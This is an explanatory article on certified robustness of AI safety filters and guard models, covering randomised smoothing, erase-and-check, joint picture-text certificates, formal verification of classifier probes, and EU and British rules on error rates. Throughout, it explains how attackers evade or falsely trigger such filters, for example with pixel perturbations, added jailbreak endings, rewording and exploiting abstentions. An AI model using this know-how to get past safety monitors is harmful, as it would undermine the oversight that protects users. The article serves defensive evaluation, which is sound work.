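1. Make many copies of x and add a random amount to every pixel value in every copy. The amounts come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the noise level.
2. Run f on each noisy copy and take the majority label.
3. On a fresh batch of noisy copies, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that f gives this label. The bound is slightly below the observed share, because a finite sample can be lucky. Cohen and colleagues accepted a 0.1% chance that it is too high.
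4. If p is above 1/2, return the label with its certified radius, R = s × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

A fraction p of a normal distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(p), measured in standard deviations from the mean. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99. The smoothed label stays the same for every altered picture whose distance from x is less than R, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

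With s = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture equally, the guarantee covers a change of only 0.58/√150,528, or about 0.0015, to each value, which is less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps. It covers a change of up to 148 steps if the attacker alters only one value.

For comparison, the smaller of the two changes that Shi and colleagues used to cause false triggers could shift every value by up to eight steps. On a picture of this size, that is a distance of up to 12.2, about 21 times R.

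An operator never sees the original of an altered picture, but the guarantee still helps because distance is the same in both directions. If the picture that arrives gets a "flag" label with radius R, and the attacker changed it by less than R, the original would have got a "flag" label too, so the alteration can't have caused it.

### Why the bound holds

Nobody can work out how a large neural network behaves on every noisy picture, so Cohen and colleagues consider the worst case among all classifiers that flag a share p of the noisy copies of x.

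When an attacker shifts the picture by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The old and new clouds overlap, so some noisy pictures are likely in both, while others become much rarer. In the worst case, f flags exactly the pictures that become rarest, which lie on the side of x facing away from the shift. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of s × Φ⁻¹(p) from x, and flags everything behind it. The shift brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by |δ|, the length of δ, and the flagged share falls to

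Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/s),

where Φ turns standard deviations back into a share. This stays above 1/2 as long as |δ| is less than s × Φ⁻¹(p), which is R. In the example, an attack of length 0.5 moves the cloud by two standard deviations, so the flagged share falls from 99% to 63% at worst.

The proof assumes nothing about f, so it works for a network of any size. R can't be increased without more information about f, because the flat-boundary classifier would change its label just beyond R.

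The vote doesn't have to be a simple majority. If the operator flags a picture whenever more than a share t of its noisy copies get a flag, the radius for a flag becomes

R = s × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(t)).

As with an ordinary threshold, a lower t makes flags harder to remove and easier to trigger.

### What the noise costs

R grows in proportion to the noise, but noise also hides details the classifier uses. Cohen and colleagues trained classifiers on noisy pictures from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 kinds of object, and measured how many labels were both correct and certified.

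| Certified distance | Noise level s | Correct without attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A guard model might lose less accuracy, because a yes-or-no label is an easier task. But more noise won't extend the guarantee to cover the attack by Shi and colleagues. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies got the same label, the radius R would be at most about 3.8 times the noise level s. A radius of 12.2 would need a noise level of about 3.2, more than three times the full range of pixel brightness, which would hide the picture completely.

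Certificates are also slow to compute. With 100,000 noisy copies, each ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Fewer copies give a looser bound. If 990 of 1,000 copies get a flag, p is only about 0.976 and R in the example drops from 0.58 to about 0.49. An operator who needs only the smoothed label, without its radius, can use 100 copies. That took 0.15 seconds per picture, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

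An attacker can also exploit abstention. A change slightly smaller than R can push the vote close to 50-50, and the classifier then often abstains even though the certificate is valid. The policy rule needs a default for abstentions, as it does for timeouts. If the default is to allow the output, the attacker has evaded the filter, and if the default is to block it, the attacker has caused a false trigger.

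### Deleting and replacing words

Words can't be changed by small numeric amounts as pixel brightness can, so smoothing for text deletes or replaces words at random. The size of an attack is then the number of words the attacker adds, removes or replaces.

Suppose the smoothing deletes each word with probability q, and an attacker has replaced k words. With probability qᵏ, the random deletion removes all k of them, and what remains is the same as if the attacker had done nothing. The flagged share can therefore fall by at most 1 − qᵏ, and the label survives if

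p − (1 − qᵏ) > 1/2.

With p = 0.99, this holds for up to six replaced words if q = 0.9, but not for even one if q = 0.5. To get a guarantee for six words, the classifier has to recognise harmful content from about a tenth of the text.

Random deletion also protects against words that the attacker inserts, since it can remove those too. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, delete a larger share of longer texts, which tolerate more deletion than short ones. Their proof accounts for an attacker who changes the deletion rate by changing the text's length. They tested the method on reviews, spam and unreliable news, with 4,000 shortened copies for each certificate. The average certified radius was over 50% larger than with earlier methods, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

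Huang and colleagues also report that the number of texts inside a typical certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That increase can correspond to only about five more edits, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of a few hundred, each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly a million to ten million.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) swaps random words for similar ones and discards the altered copies whose meaning has changed too much. The average certified radius was 1.58 words for short film reviews and 3.51 for news articles. Accuracy without an attack was 91.0% on the reviews and 84.3% on the articles. One standard attack succeeded against 41.3% of the reviews and 29.8% of the articles.

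These certificates may not be real guarantees. The radius depends on a factor for how stably the classifier treats the replacements, which Wang and colleagues assume lies between 0 and 1. A lower value gives a larger radius, so the guarantee fails if the chosen value is too low. The proof also treats two texts as identical once the smoothing has hidden the words that differ. But the method replaces each hidden word with a synonym of it, so the replacement can still depend on which word the attacker chose. Finally, the radius applies to a shortened version of each text, which a language model produces by keeping the most important words. An attacker who edits the full text might change which words the model keeps.

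### Checking every shortened version

A filter against harmful content can use a simpler rule than a majority vote. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses one called erase-and-check, which runs the filter on versions of the text with some tokens removed and flags the text if the filter flags any version.

Suppose an attacker adds an ending of up to 20 tokens to a harmful request. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full text, then on the text without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these versions is the original request, so if the filter flags that request, erase-and-check must flag the attacked text too, whatever the ending contains.

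The filter's recall on unaltered harmful requests is therefore a lower bound on its recall under attack, and it can be measured without running any attacks. It was 92% for a filter built from Llama 2, and 100% for a small classifier trained for the task, though on only 120 bluntly worded requests. A majority vote over the same versions could guarantee the label only against endings at most half as long, because most of the versions would have to be harmful.

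The number of checks depends heavily on where the attacker may add tokens. For a text of 100 tokens:

| What the attacker may add | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| An ending of up to 20 tokens | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens, anywhere | 166,751 |

The last figure counts the full text plus every way to remove one, two or three tokens (1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700). For a 1,000-token reply, the count would be about 167 million. Kumar and colleagues tested only prompts, and their safe prompts averaged about 14 tokens. Even so, checking every way to remove up to six tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

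Each check is another chance for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless versions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 2% with 21 checks and practically 100% with 166,751. The shortened versions resemble one another, so the errors are not fully independent and the true rate is lower. But shortening can create new errors, for instance by removing the word "not".

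Kumar and colleagues limited the problem by training their small classifier on shortened harmless prompts. With endings of up to 20 tokens, it passed 98% of harmless prompts, compared with 97% for the Llama 2 filter. A 2% false-alarm rate would still be far too high for a large service, with about 2 million false alarms in 100 million exchanges.

Checking only some of the versions is faster but loses the guarantee. In one test, checking a random 30% of them caught over 90% of attacked prompts. The attacks in that test targeted only the filter, so an attacker who also prepared for the random checks might do better.

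Erase-and-check offers no protection against false triggers. Kumar and colleagues thought attackers were unlikely to cause them deliberately, since users have no reason to get their own harmless prompts rejected. A year later, Zhang and colleagues showed why someone might want to get another person's harmless prompts rejected. Erase-and-check would probably make this easier, because it rejects a prompt if the classifier labels any one of the versions it checks as harmful.

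### A certificate for pictures and text together

LLaVA-Guard, one of the guard models that Shi and colleagues attacked successfully, checks a picture and its accompanying text against a written policy. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies LLaVA-Guard's "unsafe" labels against an attacker who changes both the picture and the text.

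The attacker starts with a picture-text pair that LLaVA-Guard labels unsafe and wants the label "safe". They may change the picture by a distance of up to D and add up to k tokens to the end of the text, but they can't change the policy. In a harder version, they may replace up to k tokens anywhere in the text.

Two separate certificates wouldn't be enough. One might cover any picture change up to a distance of 4 if the text is unchanged, and another might cover three added tokens if the picture is unchanged. An attacker who altered both the picture and the text could still change the label, because each alteration uses up part of the same safety margin.

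Delattre and colleagues therefore add noise to both the picture and the text. They add Gaussian noise to the picture, and a second model partly removes it before the picture goes to LLaVA-Guard. Each token in the text's space for the ending has a 25% chance of being replaced with a random one. LLaVA-Guard then labels 10,000 noisy pairs.

The bound again comes from the worst classifier consistent with p, but how rare a noisy pair becomes now depends on the picture and the text together. Let Q(z) be the probability that the noise produces the text z before the attack, Q′(z) the probability afterwards, and ρ(z) = Q′(z)/Q(z). The calculation first finds the number c for which

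Σ Q(z) × Φ(A(z)) = p, with A(z) = D/(2s) + (s/D) × (c − ln ρ(z)).

The share of "unsafe" labels after the attack is then at least

Σ Q′(z) × Φ(A(z) − D/s).

If the attacker doesn't change the text, ρ(z) is 1 for every z, A(z) equals Φ⁻¹(p), and the result is the same as for pictures only. Because the text noise picks tokens at random, all added endings of the same length give the same bound, so one calculation covers them all.

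#### The certified radii

The main test used internet memes whose picture and text are each safe alone but unsafe together. Delattre and colleagues found 400 such pairs and averaged the radii across 100 of them for which at least one method gave a useful guarantee. An average over all 400 would presumably be lower.

| Noise on | Average picture radius | Average certified ending |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 3.99 | 0 tokens |
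| Text only | 0 | 3.26 tokens |
| Both | 3.76 (with one added token) | 3.07 tokens |

Protecting the picture and text jointly was therefore almost as effective as protecting each separately. In 126 suitable pairs from a second benchmark, the averages were similar, at 3.37 for the picture and 3.62 tokens for the text.

The guarantees are still small for text. For a picture change of up to 0.5 and an ending of up to three tokens, the method certified 38% of pairs at a noise level of 0.5 and 36% at a level of 1. It certified almost no pairs for endings of five tokens or more, and the computed endings in jailbreak research are often about 20 tokens long. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere, the method certified an average of 0.33 token replacements per pair, so at least two-thirds of the pairs had no guarantee against a single replacement. Delattre and colleagues point out that changing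 one or two words is often enough to switch the model's decision about an unsafe prompt.

With stronger text noise, certificates cover longer endings but fewer pairs. Raising the chance of replacement from 10% to 50% lengthened the average certified ending from 2.29 to 4.00 tokens but cut the share of certified pairs from 82% to 59%.

#### Accuracy lost, and a very low threshold

For the accuracy test, Delattre and colleagues selected pairs that LLaVA-Guard already flagged, so it labelled every pair correctly before they added noise. The table shows how many it still labelled correctly with noise but no attack.

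| Picture noise s | Text noise in the ending only | Text noise throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 32.4% |
| 0.5 | 94.0% | 33.8% |
| 1.0 | 91.0% | 32.9% |

Protecting against added endings thus lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points at the two noise levels used for certification. Protecting against replacements anywhere lost about two-thirds of the correct labels, because the noise garbled the message itself. All these pairs were unsafe, so the lost labels are unsafe pairs that the classifier missed. Delattre and colleagues report no false-alarm rate on ordinary safe pairs.

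That omission matters because the certificates use a very low threshold. The smoothed classifier labels a pair unsafe if LLaVA-Guard classifies more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, or about 1 in 22,000, as unsafe. For p = 0.99 and s = 1, the formula for pictures alone gives a radius of 6.2 at this threshold, compared with 2.3 for a majority vote. Much of the certified robustness therefore comes from the low threshold.

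One "unsafe" label among 10,000 noisy copies is enough to exceed the threshold. Delattre and colleagues checked that picture noise alone didn't produce such labels, which is somewhat reassuring, but random words in the text still could. These settings also can't certify a "safe" label, so the method protects against evasion but not against false triggers. Even if none of the 10,000 copies is labelled "unsafe", the true share of "unsafe" labels could be as high as 0.046% at 99% confidence, ten times the threshold.

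The paper's own attack on 20 pairs achieved a score of about 74% for "safe" labels within the certified limits, compared with the 99.995% needed to break the guarantee. The attack would have succeeded if the threshold had been a majority vote.

Each certificate took about 500 seconds on an H100 chip, compared with 156 seconds for the picture alone. A faster version took 44 seconds but reduced the average picture radius from 2.07 to 1.55. No service could do this for every upload. A service might be able to run the method before banning a user, but a certified "unsafe" label would be poor grounds for a ban because the method needs so little evidence to produce one.

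### Certifying a model that writes replies

Randomised smoothing counts votes for labels, but a model that generates text may word every reply differently. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by using a second model to label each reply. The method adds noise to a picture many times while keeping the user's text fixed, runs the main model on each noisy version, and counts how many replies the second model labels harmless.

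The judge makes mistakes, so the share it labels harmless, j, may differ from the true share p. If it mislabels harmful and harmless replies equally often, at a rate e below 1/2, then

j = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and so p = (j − e)/(1 − 2e).

For j = 0.90 and e = 0.05, p is about 0.944. With s = 0.5, the correction raises the radius from 0.64 to 0.80. But the correction requires the actual error rate. If the operator knows only that e is at most 0.05, using 0.05 could overstate p. The safe choice is to use j itself. Seferis and colleagues show that j never exceeds p when j is more than 1/2 and the two kinds of error are equally common.

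Real judges often make one kind of error more than the other, either missing harmful replies or flagging harmless ones. Suppose a judge never flags a harmless reply but misses 30% of the harmful ones. If it labels 90% of replies harmless, only about 86% really are, and the radius based on 90% is too large. The miss rate can also rise under attack, or merely because a reply is written as a story, as Eiras and colleagues found. Whatever the judge's errors, its majority label is guaranteed to stay the same within the radius based on j, but that label may be wrong.

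The guarantee also doesn't apply to any single reply. At the edge of the radius, almost half of the replies could be harmful while the majority remains harmless. A service that generates one reply and sends it to the user would need a much stricter threshold than 1/2, or a separate check of that reply.

Seferis and colleagues tested the method on the open model LLaVA 1.6, with Google's Gemma 2 as the judge and requests from earlier jailbreak research. They also derived an estimate of how much radius is lost with fewer samples. For n noisy pictures, the average radius is about

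1 − 1.64z/√n

of what unlimited sampling would give, where z is 3.29 at their confidence level. The formula predicts that 100 samples give about half the radius of 10,000, and the experiments agreed. On four high-end chips, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for an ordinary reply. This makes smoothing much more practical than Cohen and colleagues' 100,000 samples would suggest, though it still multiplies the computing needed for each answer. The certificate covers only changes to the picture, so a user who rewords the request is outside it.

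### Paraphrases, new content and wrong labels

The size of an edit to text or an image is a poor measure of how much an attacker has changed its meaning. A translation can replace every word of a harmful text and still be harmful. Adding "not" can reverse an instruction. Huang and colleagues concede that the number of edits is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning. A guarantee that covers six changed words does not protect against a rewording like the one that got Bassani and Sanchez's attack past Granite Guardian.

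An attacker can also ask the AI to present the same information as a story, a table or a computer program. An operator can calculate a certificate for this new output, but if the classifier misses the harm, the certificate guarantees that the incorrect "pass" label survives small changes. A large radius then means that many similar harmful outputs would also pass.

Smoothing certifies false alarms as readily as correct labels. Some of the false alarms that Stable Diffusion's filter raised on pictures of Donald Trump might well survive added noise and be certified. When a user appeals, the certified radius is therefore no evidence that the label was right.

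A small edit can change the correct label. If one new word turns a safety warning into dangerous advice, a classifier with a certified radius of one word must give both texts the same label, so it mislabels one of them. Certificates that cover regions of a model's internal activations, instead of pixels or words, might follow meaning more closely, but someone would still have to show which texts fall inside those regions.

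## Formal verification of guardrail classifiers

Formal verification proves that a program or network behaves correctly on every input in a stated set, without the small chance of error that sampling leaves in randomised smoothing. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) drew regions around the activations of known toxic texts and tried to prove that a classifier flags everything inside them. None of the three classifiers they trained passed with any of the box-shaped regions. This result is weak evidence of how safe the classifiers are, and a pass would also have proved less than it seems to.

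### Why the whole classifier is out of reach

A verifier needs an exact description of the inputs, and no such description exists for harmful texts. Limiting the length of the texts defines an exact set, but it contains too many to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all.

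The verifier also has to follow the inputs through the network. Exact methods turn the network into a system of constraints and search for a counterexample. Faster methods pass upper and lower limits from layer to layer, but the limits become looser with each layer. Both work poorly on transformers, the networks behind today's language models. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer benchmark made of image classifiers with two or three layers, which its designers shrank to make verification feasible. Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model that Kezins and colleagues used, has 32 layers. The competition's text benchmark uses a network with 128 hidden units that takes a 30-number summary of each sentence as input, and the tools don't verify the language model that produces the summary.

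Kezins and colleagues avoid both problems by skipping almost the entire network. The transformer turns a text into a list of activations x, and the final layer turns those into a score:

f(x) = σ(w · x + b)

This is the formula for Anthropic's linear probe, where w is the weights. Kezins and colleagues verify only this last step, and they define "harmful" as a region of activations rather than a set of texts. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) had already used patterns of neuron activity in a similar way for handwritten digits.

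The method should also work for guard models that answer "safe" or "unsafe", such as Llama Guard. The score calculated from the probabilities of those two words reduces to the same formula, where w is the difference between the two words' weights.

### Checking a box

To build a region, Kezins and colleagues run known toxic texts through the classifier and draw a box around their activations. In each dimension i, the box runs from the lowest value, lᵢ, to the highest, uᵢ. The lowest logit anywhere in the box is

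z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

Each term involves only one dimension, so the verifier can minimise the terms separately. It takes the lower limit where the weight is positive and the upper limit where the weight is negative. The score increases with the logit, so the lowest score in the box is σ(z_min), where z_min is the lowest logit. If that score exceeds the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box, and the box is certified.

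Suppose there are two dimensions, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.3, and the box runs from 0.5 to 1 in the first dimension and from 0.2 to 0.8 in the second. Then

z_min = 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.3 = −0.1,

and the lowest score is about 0.475. With a threshold of 0.5, certification fails. The centre of the box scores 0.67, and the points that score too low form a small triangle in one corner that covers less than 1% of the box. If the box began at 0.6 instead of 0.5 in the first dimension, the lowest score would be 0.525 and the box would pass.

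A box can contain a lot of empty space if the activations lie along a diagonal. Kezins and colleagues therefore rotate the activations until the sides of the box follow the main directions of the data, a method they adapted from *ANTONIO* (2023). They rotate the weights in the same way, which leaves every score unchanged. They also tried clustering the texts and drawing a smaller box around each cluster.

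### Gaussian clusters

The probabilistic version replaces the box with one or more Gaussian clusters, multi-dimensional versions of the normal distribution, fitted to the same activations. Cluster c has a share πc of the texts, a mean μc and a covariance matrix Σc, which describes its spread. A weighted sum of normally distributed values is itself normally distributed, so the logits in each cluster follow a normal distribution too. With threshold t, the share of the modelled activations that the classifier flags is

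Σ πc × Φ((w · μc + b − ln(t/(1 − t))) / √(wᵀΣcw)),

where the sum runs over the clusters. The fraction inside Φ is the distance from the cluster's average logit down to the threshold, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose one cluster lies at the centre of the box in the example, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each dimension. Its logits have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. The threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, so the classifier flags 99.9% of the cluster, even though the box around much the same region failed verification.

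### The results

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers on the Aegis 2.0 collection, starting from Llama-3.1-8B and two older language models, BERT and GPT-2. They then built the regions from 10,000 toxic exchanges in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech.

Each classifier was tested at two thresholds, both chosen on a test set of 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts. The best threshold balances misses against false alarms. The cautious threshold is the lowest score of any toxic text in the test set, so the classifier catches all 100 by design. The two thresholds are the same for Llama. Every type of box failed at both thresholds for all three classifiers. The table shows the results for Gaussian clusters beside the number of test texts flagged, which is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

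| Classifier and threshold | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Gaussian coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, best (0.37) | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 90% |
| GPT-2, cautious (0.15) | 100 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 98% |
| BERT, best (0.48) | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 55% |
| BERT, cautious (0.13) | 100 of 100 | 59 of 100 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both (0.80) | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 80% |

At the cautious threshold of 0.13, BERT's coverage rises from 55% to 100%, but it also flags 59 of the 100 harmless texts. The 100% must be rounded, since at least one of the 10,000 toxic texts scored 0.070, below the threshold.

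A sample of 100 harmless texts is far too small to show whether any of these classifiers would be usable. A classifier that raised no false alarms on the sample could still have an actual false-alarm rate of 3%, 60 times the rate Anthropic measured on its production traffic.

### What the failed boxes prove

The lowest scores among the 10,000 toxic texts were 0.070 for BERT, 0.003 for Llama and 0.002 for GPT-2, all below both thresholds. The single box is built to contain all of these texts, so it could not have passed. Kezins and colleagues cite the low scores as evidence that the failures are real and not just a product of the box's shape. They are right about the single boxes, but running the classifier on the 10,000 texts finds the same failures and also shows which texts caused them. The evidence is less clear for the smaller boxes, because the clustering method can leave out unusual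 texts and the paper doesn't report whether each failed box contains a toxic text that the classifier missed.

Some of the misses may be correct decisions. In one of the two examples Kezins and colleagues print, the prompt is a list of sexist remarks, but the reply is harmless filler about news articles. A classifier that labels outputs should arguably let that reply through.

Large boxes would probably fail verification even without any known misses, because the worst corner combines the worst value in every dimension, and small contributions add up, as they do in pixel attacks on images. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions. If each could vary by 1 in either direction and had a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, the worst corner would lower the logit by 41. But an attacker can't set activations directly, as they can with pixels.

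The worst corner may therefore correspond to no text at all, in which case no algorithm could recover a text from it. But Kezins and colleagues go too far when they say that turning a failing point back into text is fundamentally impossible. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that models of the same type as GPT-2 and Llama almost surely give different texts different activations at the last token, so in principle those activations identify the text. Their recovery algorithm needs the activations at every token, though, and they leave open how to recover the text efficiently from the last token's activations alone.

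#### What the boxes contain

A failed verification matters only if the box contains mostly harmful texts. To check this, Kezins and colleagues built the boxes from 9,900 toxic texts and tested them on 100 other toxic texts and the 100 harmless ones. GPT-2's single box contained 83% of the new toxic texts, but also between 44 and 65 of the harmless ones, depending on how they defined precision. A classifier would have to flag all of those harmless texts to pass on this box, so failing is arguably the better result here.

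Llama's single box captured only 23% of the new toxic texts. Dividing it into smaller boxes raised the share to at most 28%. Kezins and colleagues conclude that Llama spreads harmful texts over a wide, irregular region.

The number of dimensions may explain much of this. A new text falls outside the box if it sets a new record, high or low, in even one dimension. If it comes from the same source as the 9,900 others, the chance of a record in any given dimension is 2/9,901. With 4,096 independent dimensions, the chance of no record at all is

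(1 − 2/9,901)⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 44%.

The standard small version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so the same calculation gives 86%, close to the measured 83%. Real dimensions aren't independent, and Kezins and colleagues fitted the rotation to the 9,900 texts, so the box fits those texts more tightly than it would fit new ones. Even so, a low capture rate in so many dimensions is weak evidence that Llama represents harm in an unusually scattered way.

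### What the Gaussian coverage proves

The coverage figures are guarantees only if the activations follow the fitted Gaussians, and for two of the classifiers they seem not to. At its best threshold, BERT flagged 86 of the 100 toxic test texts, far more than its 55% coverage suggests. Llama's 80% coverage implies that a fifth of toxic texts score below its threshold. A random sample of 100 would then almost certainly include some, but this one had none. Either the Gaussians fit badly or the test texts were unusually easy. For Llama, Kezins and colleagues had too few texts to estimate all the correlations between dimensions, so they ignored them, which could easily distort the result.

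BERT's region is a single cluster, so its coverage depends only on the average and spread of the logits for the 10,000 texts. Counting the share of those texts that scored above the threshold would have been simpler and more informative, and would have required no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

### What a pass would prove

If a box passed the check, the classifier would be certain to flag any text whose activations fall inside it, including new texts and texts designed as attacks. The check takes only one pass through the dimensions. But the transformer determines whether a harmful text's activations fall inside the box, and Kezins and colleagues don't verify the transformer. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a request that an attacker has reworded until its activations leave the box. Even when nobody was trying to evade the classifier, 77% of new toxic texts fell outside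 Llama's box.

Any classifier, however bad, passes verification on the region of all activations that score above its threshold, because the final layer flags those activations by definition. A certificate is therefore informative only if there is separate evidence about which texts the region contains.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured this problem on small networks that decide whether a question is medical. They drew boxes around summaries of known questions, then counted how many boxes passed verification and how many of 11,209 reworded questions fell inside them.

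| Region around each known question | Boxes that passed | Reworded questions captured |
|---|---|---|
| Very small cube | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube ten times as wide | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around machine-written rewordings | 50.09% | 28.74% |

Almost all the very small cubes passed verification, but together they captured only ten reworded questions. Boxes that followed the meaning of the text passed much more often than wider cubes that captured a similar share of the reworded questions. A more exact verifier raised the pass rate to 62% for the boxes and 38% for the wider cubes. Casadio and colleagues recommend that researchers always report the capture rate alongside the pass rate.

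They also warn that a box can contain sentences with the wrong meaning. In a related test, a language model reworded a question about whether the user was talking to a human into one about whether someone enjoys conversation. If both questions fall in the same certified box, one of them is certified with the wrong label, which can also happen with smoothing.

### Later work

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Kezins and colleagues, but later work has extended exact certificates beyond the final layer. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, built a very small toxicity classifier that reads a comment word by word and updates an internal state using only linear steps. An attacker may shift the embedding of each word slightly. If each word adds at most e to the uncertainty about the state, and each step multiplies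 the earlier uncertainty by at most a, the total after T words is at most

e × (1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1)).

If a is below 1, this never exceeds e/(1 − a), however long the comment is. With a = 0.999, the limit after 64 words is about 62e. A version trained without any constraint had a = 1.091, which raises the limit to about 2,900e. For shifts of up to 0.0001, Thapliyal certified 59% of correctly labelled comments with the constrained version and 41% with the unconstrained one. For shifts of up to 0.002, the figures were 13% and zero.

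These certificates cover the whole classifier from the word embeddings onward, but nobody has proved which changes of wording correspond to an embedding shift of a given size. They also don't cover the larger jailbreak detector in the same study. An attacker who saw only that detector's scores and swapped individual words evaded it on 93% of plainly worded harmful prompts.

Other researchers offer statistical guarantees about error rates instead of proofs about regions. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a toxicity classifier's error rate is above a chosen limit, while allowing for mistakes by the models that judge it. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, calculate an upper limit on the risk of unsafe text from a system that rewrites passages its guard model flags. But they define risk by the guard model's score, so harmful text that the model confidently labels safe counts as safe.

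The simplest guarantee of this kind requires only a random sample with reliable labels. If a classifier flags all of 3,000 toxic texts drawn at random from some source, its operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.1% of toxic texts from that source. Unlike the box certificates, this result covers the whole classifier and real texts, but it does not apply once an attacker chooses the texts.

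## What European and British rules require of automated labels

A company can estimate its classifier's error rate from a random sample, but European and British rules rarely specify how to draw that sample or how low the rate must be. Some rules only require companies to publish their error rates. Others require robustness against attack, which a random sample can't demonstrate. These rules apply to whole classes of company or technology, whereas the US order of June 2026 covered two named models.

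| Rule | Who must follow it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 15 (error rates) | Online intermediaries, except most small firms | Applies |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 (reasons) | Services that store users' content | Applies |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 (complaints) | Online platforms, except most small firms | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 15 (robustness) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
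| AI Act, Article 50 (marking) | Providers of systems that generate content | Applies; the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December |
| General-purpose AI code of practice | Developers that sign it | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
| Ofcom's accuracy standards | Developers who want their detection tools accredited | Draft of May 2026, needs ministerial approval |
| Ofcom's new code measures | Certain online services | Decided in November 2026, expected to apply from early 2027 |

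### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates services that carry or store content provided by their users. It clearly covers a platform where people post AI-generated pictures, but it is less clear how it applies to a chatbot, which generates the content itself.

Article 15 has required providers of intermediary services to report on their content moderation at least once a year since 17 February 2024, according to the European Commission. The reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Micro and small firms are exempt unless they run a very large platform, one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Very large platforms must report twice a year and break down their accuracy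 figures by official EU language.

The DSA doesn't define accuracy, so a platform can report the share of all labels that are correct. When violations are rare, that figure reveals little about how many of them the classifier misses.

Article 17 requires a service that restricts someone's content or account to send that person a statement of reasons, which *Automated Transparency* (2024) describes as a "clear and specific" explanation of the decision. The statement must say whether software detected the content or made the decision. Platforms also send anonymised copies to a public database. A guard model that writes out its reasoning could help draft these statements, but it might invent policy wording, as OpenAI warns its safeguard models can.

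Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, about content that the platform wrongly removed or, if they had reported it, wrongly left up. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, which the platform can't make solely by automated means. Human review is probably the most useful right in the DSA for someone whose harmless picture an attacker has altered to set off a filter, though it helps only those who complain.

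### Why published error rates are hard to compare

A platform can calculate the error rate of its automated removals in several ways. Suppose its software removes a million posts, users appeal against 50,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 10,000 posts. The error rate is then 1% of removals or 20% of appeals. If staff also recheck a random sample of all the removals and judge 6% to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 6%. The recheck is the best of the three methods because most people who lose a post never appeal.

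By the same two methods, Anthropic's error rate for account bans in the first half of 2026 would be less than 0.4% as a share of bans, or about 11% as a share of appeals.

All three calculations cover only posts that the software removed. They estimate the share of flags that were wrong, which is 1 minus precision, and don't count harmful posts that stayed up. A platform could therefore improve all three figures by removing only the most obvious cases.

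Averages can also hide high error rates on the labels that matter most. If 90% of automated removals are spam with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% are hate speech with an error rate of 20%, the overall rate is 2.45%. Another platform with the same classifiers but less spam would report a much higher rate. Two platforms may also have different policies, so the same post is a correct removal on one and an error on the other.

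*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out common templates to make transparency reports more uniform. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*, earlier reports differed in file formats, labels and categories, and readers can now easily compare the number of moderation decisions across platforms. Error rates still aren't comparable if each platform measures errors in its own way. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) assessed the quality of the data that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU reported after the change, and found shortcomings.

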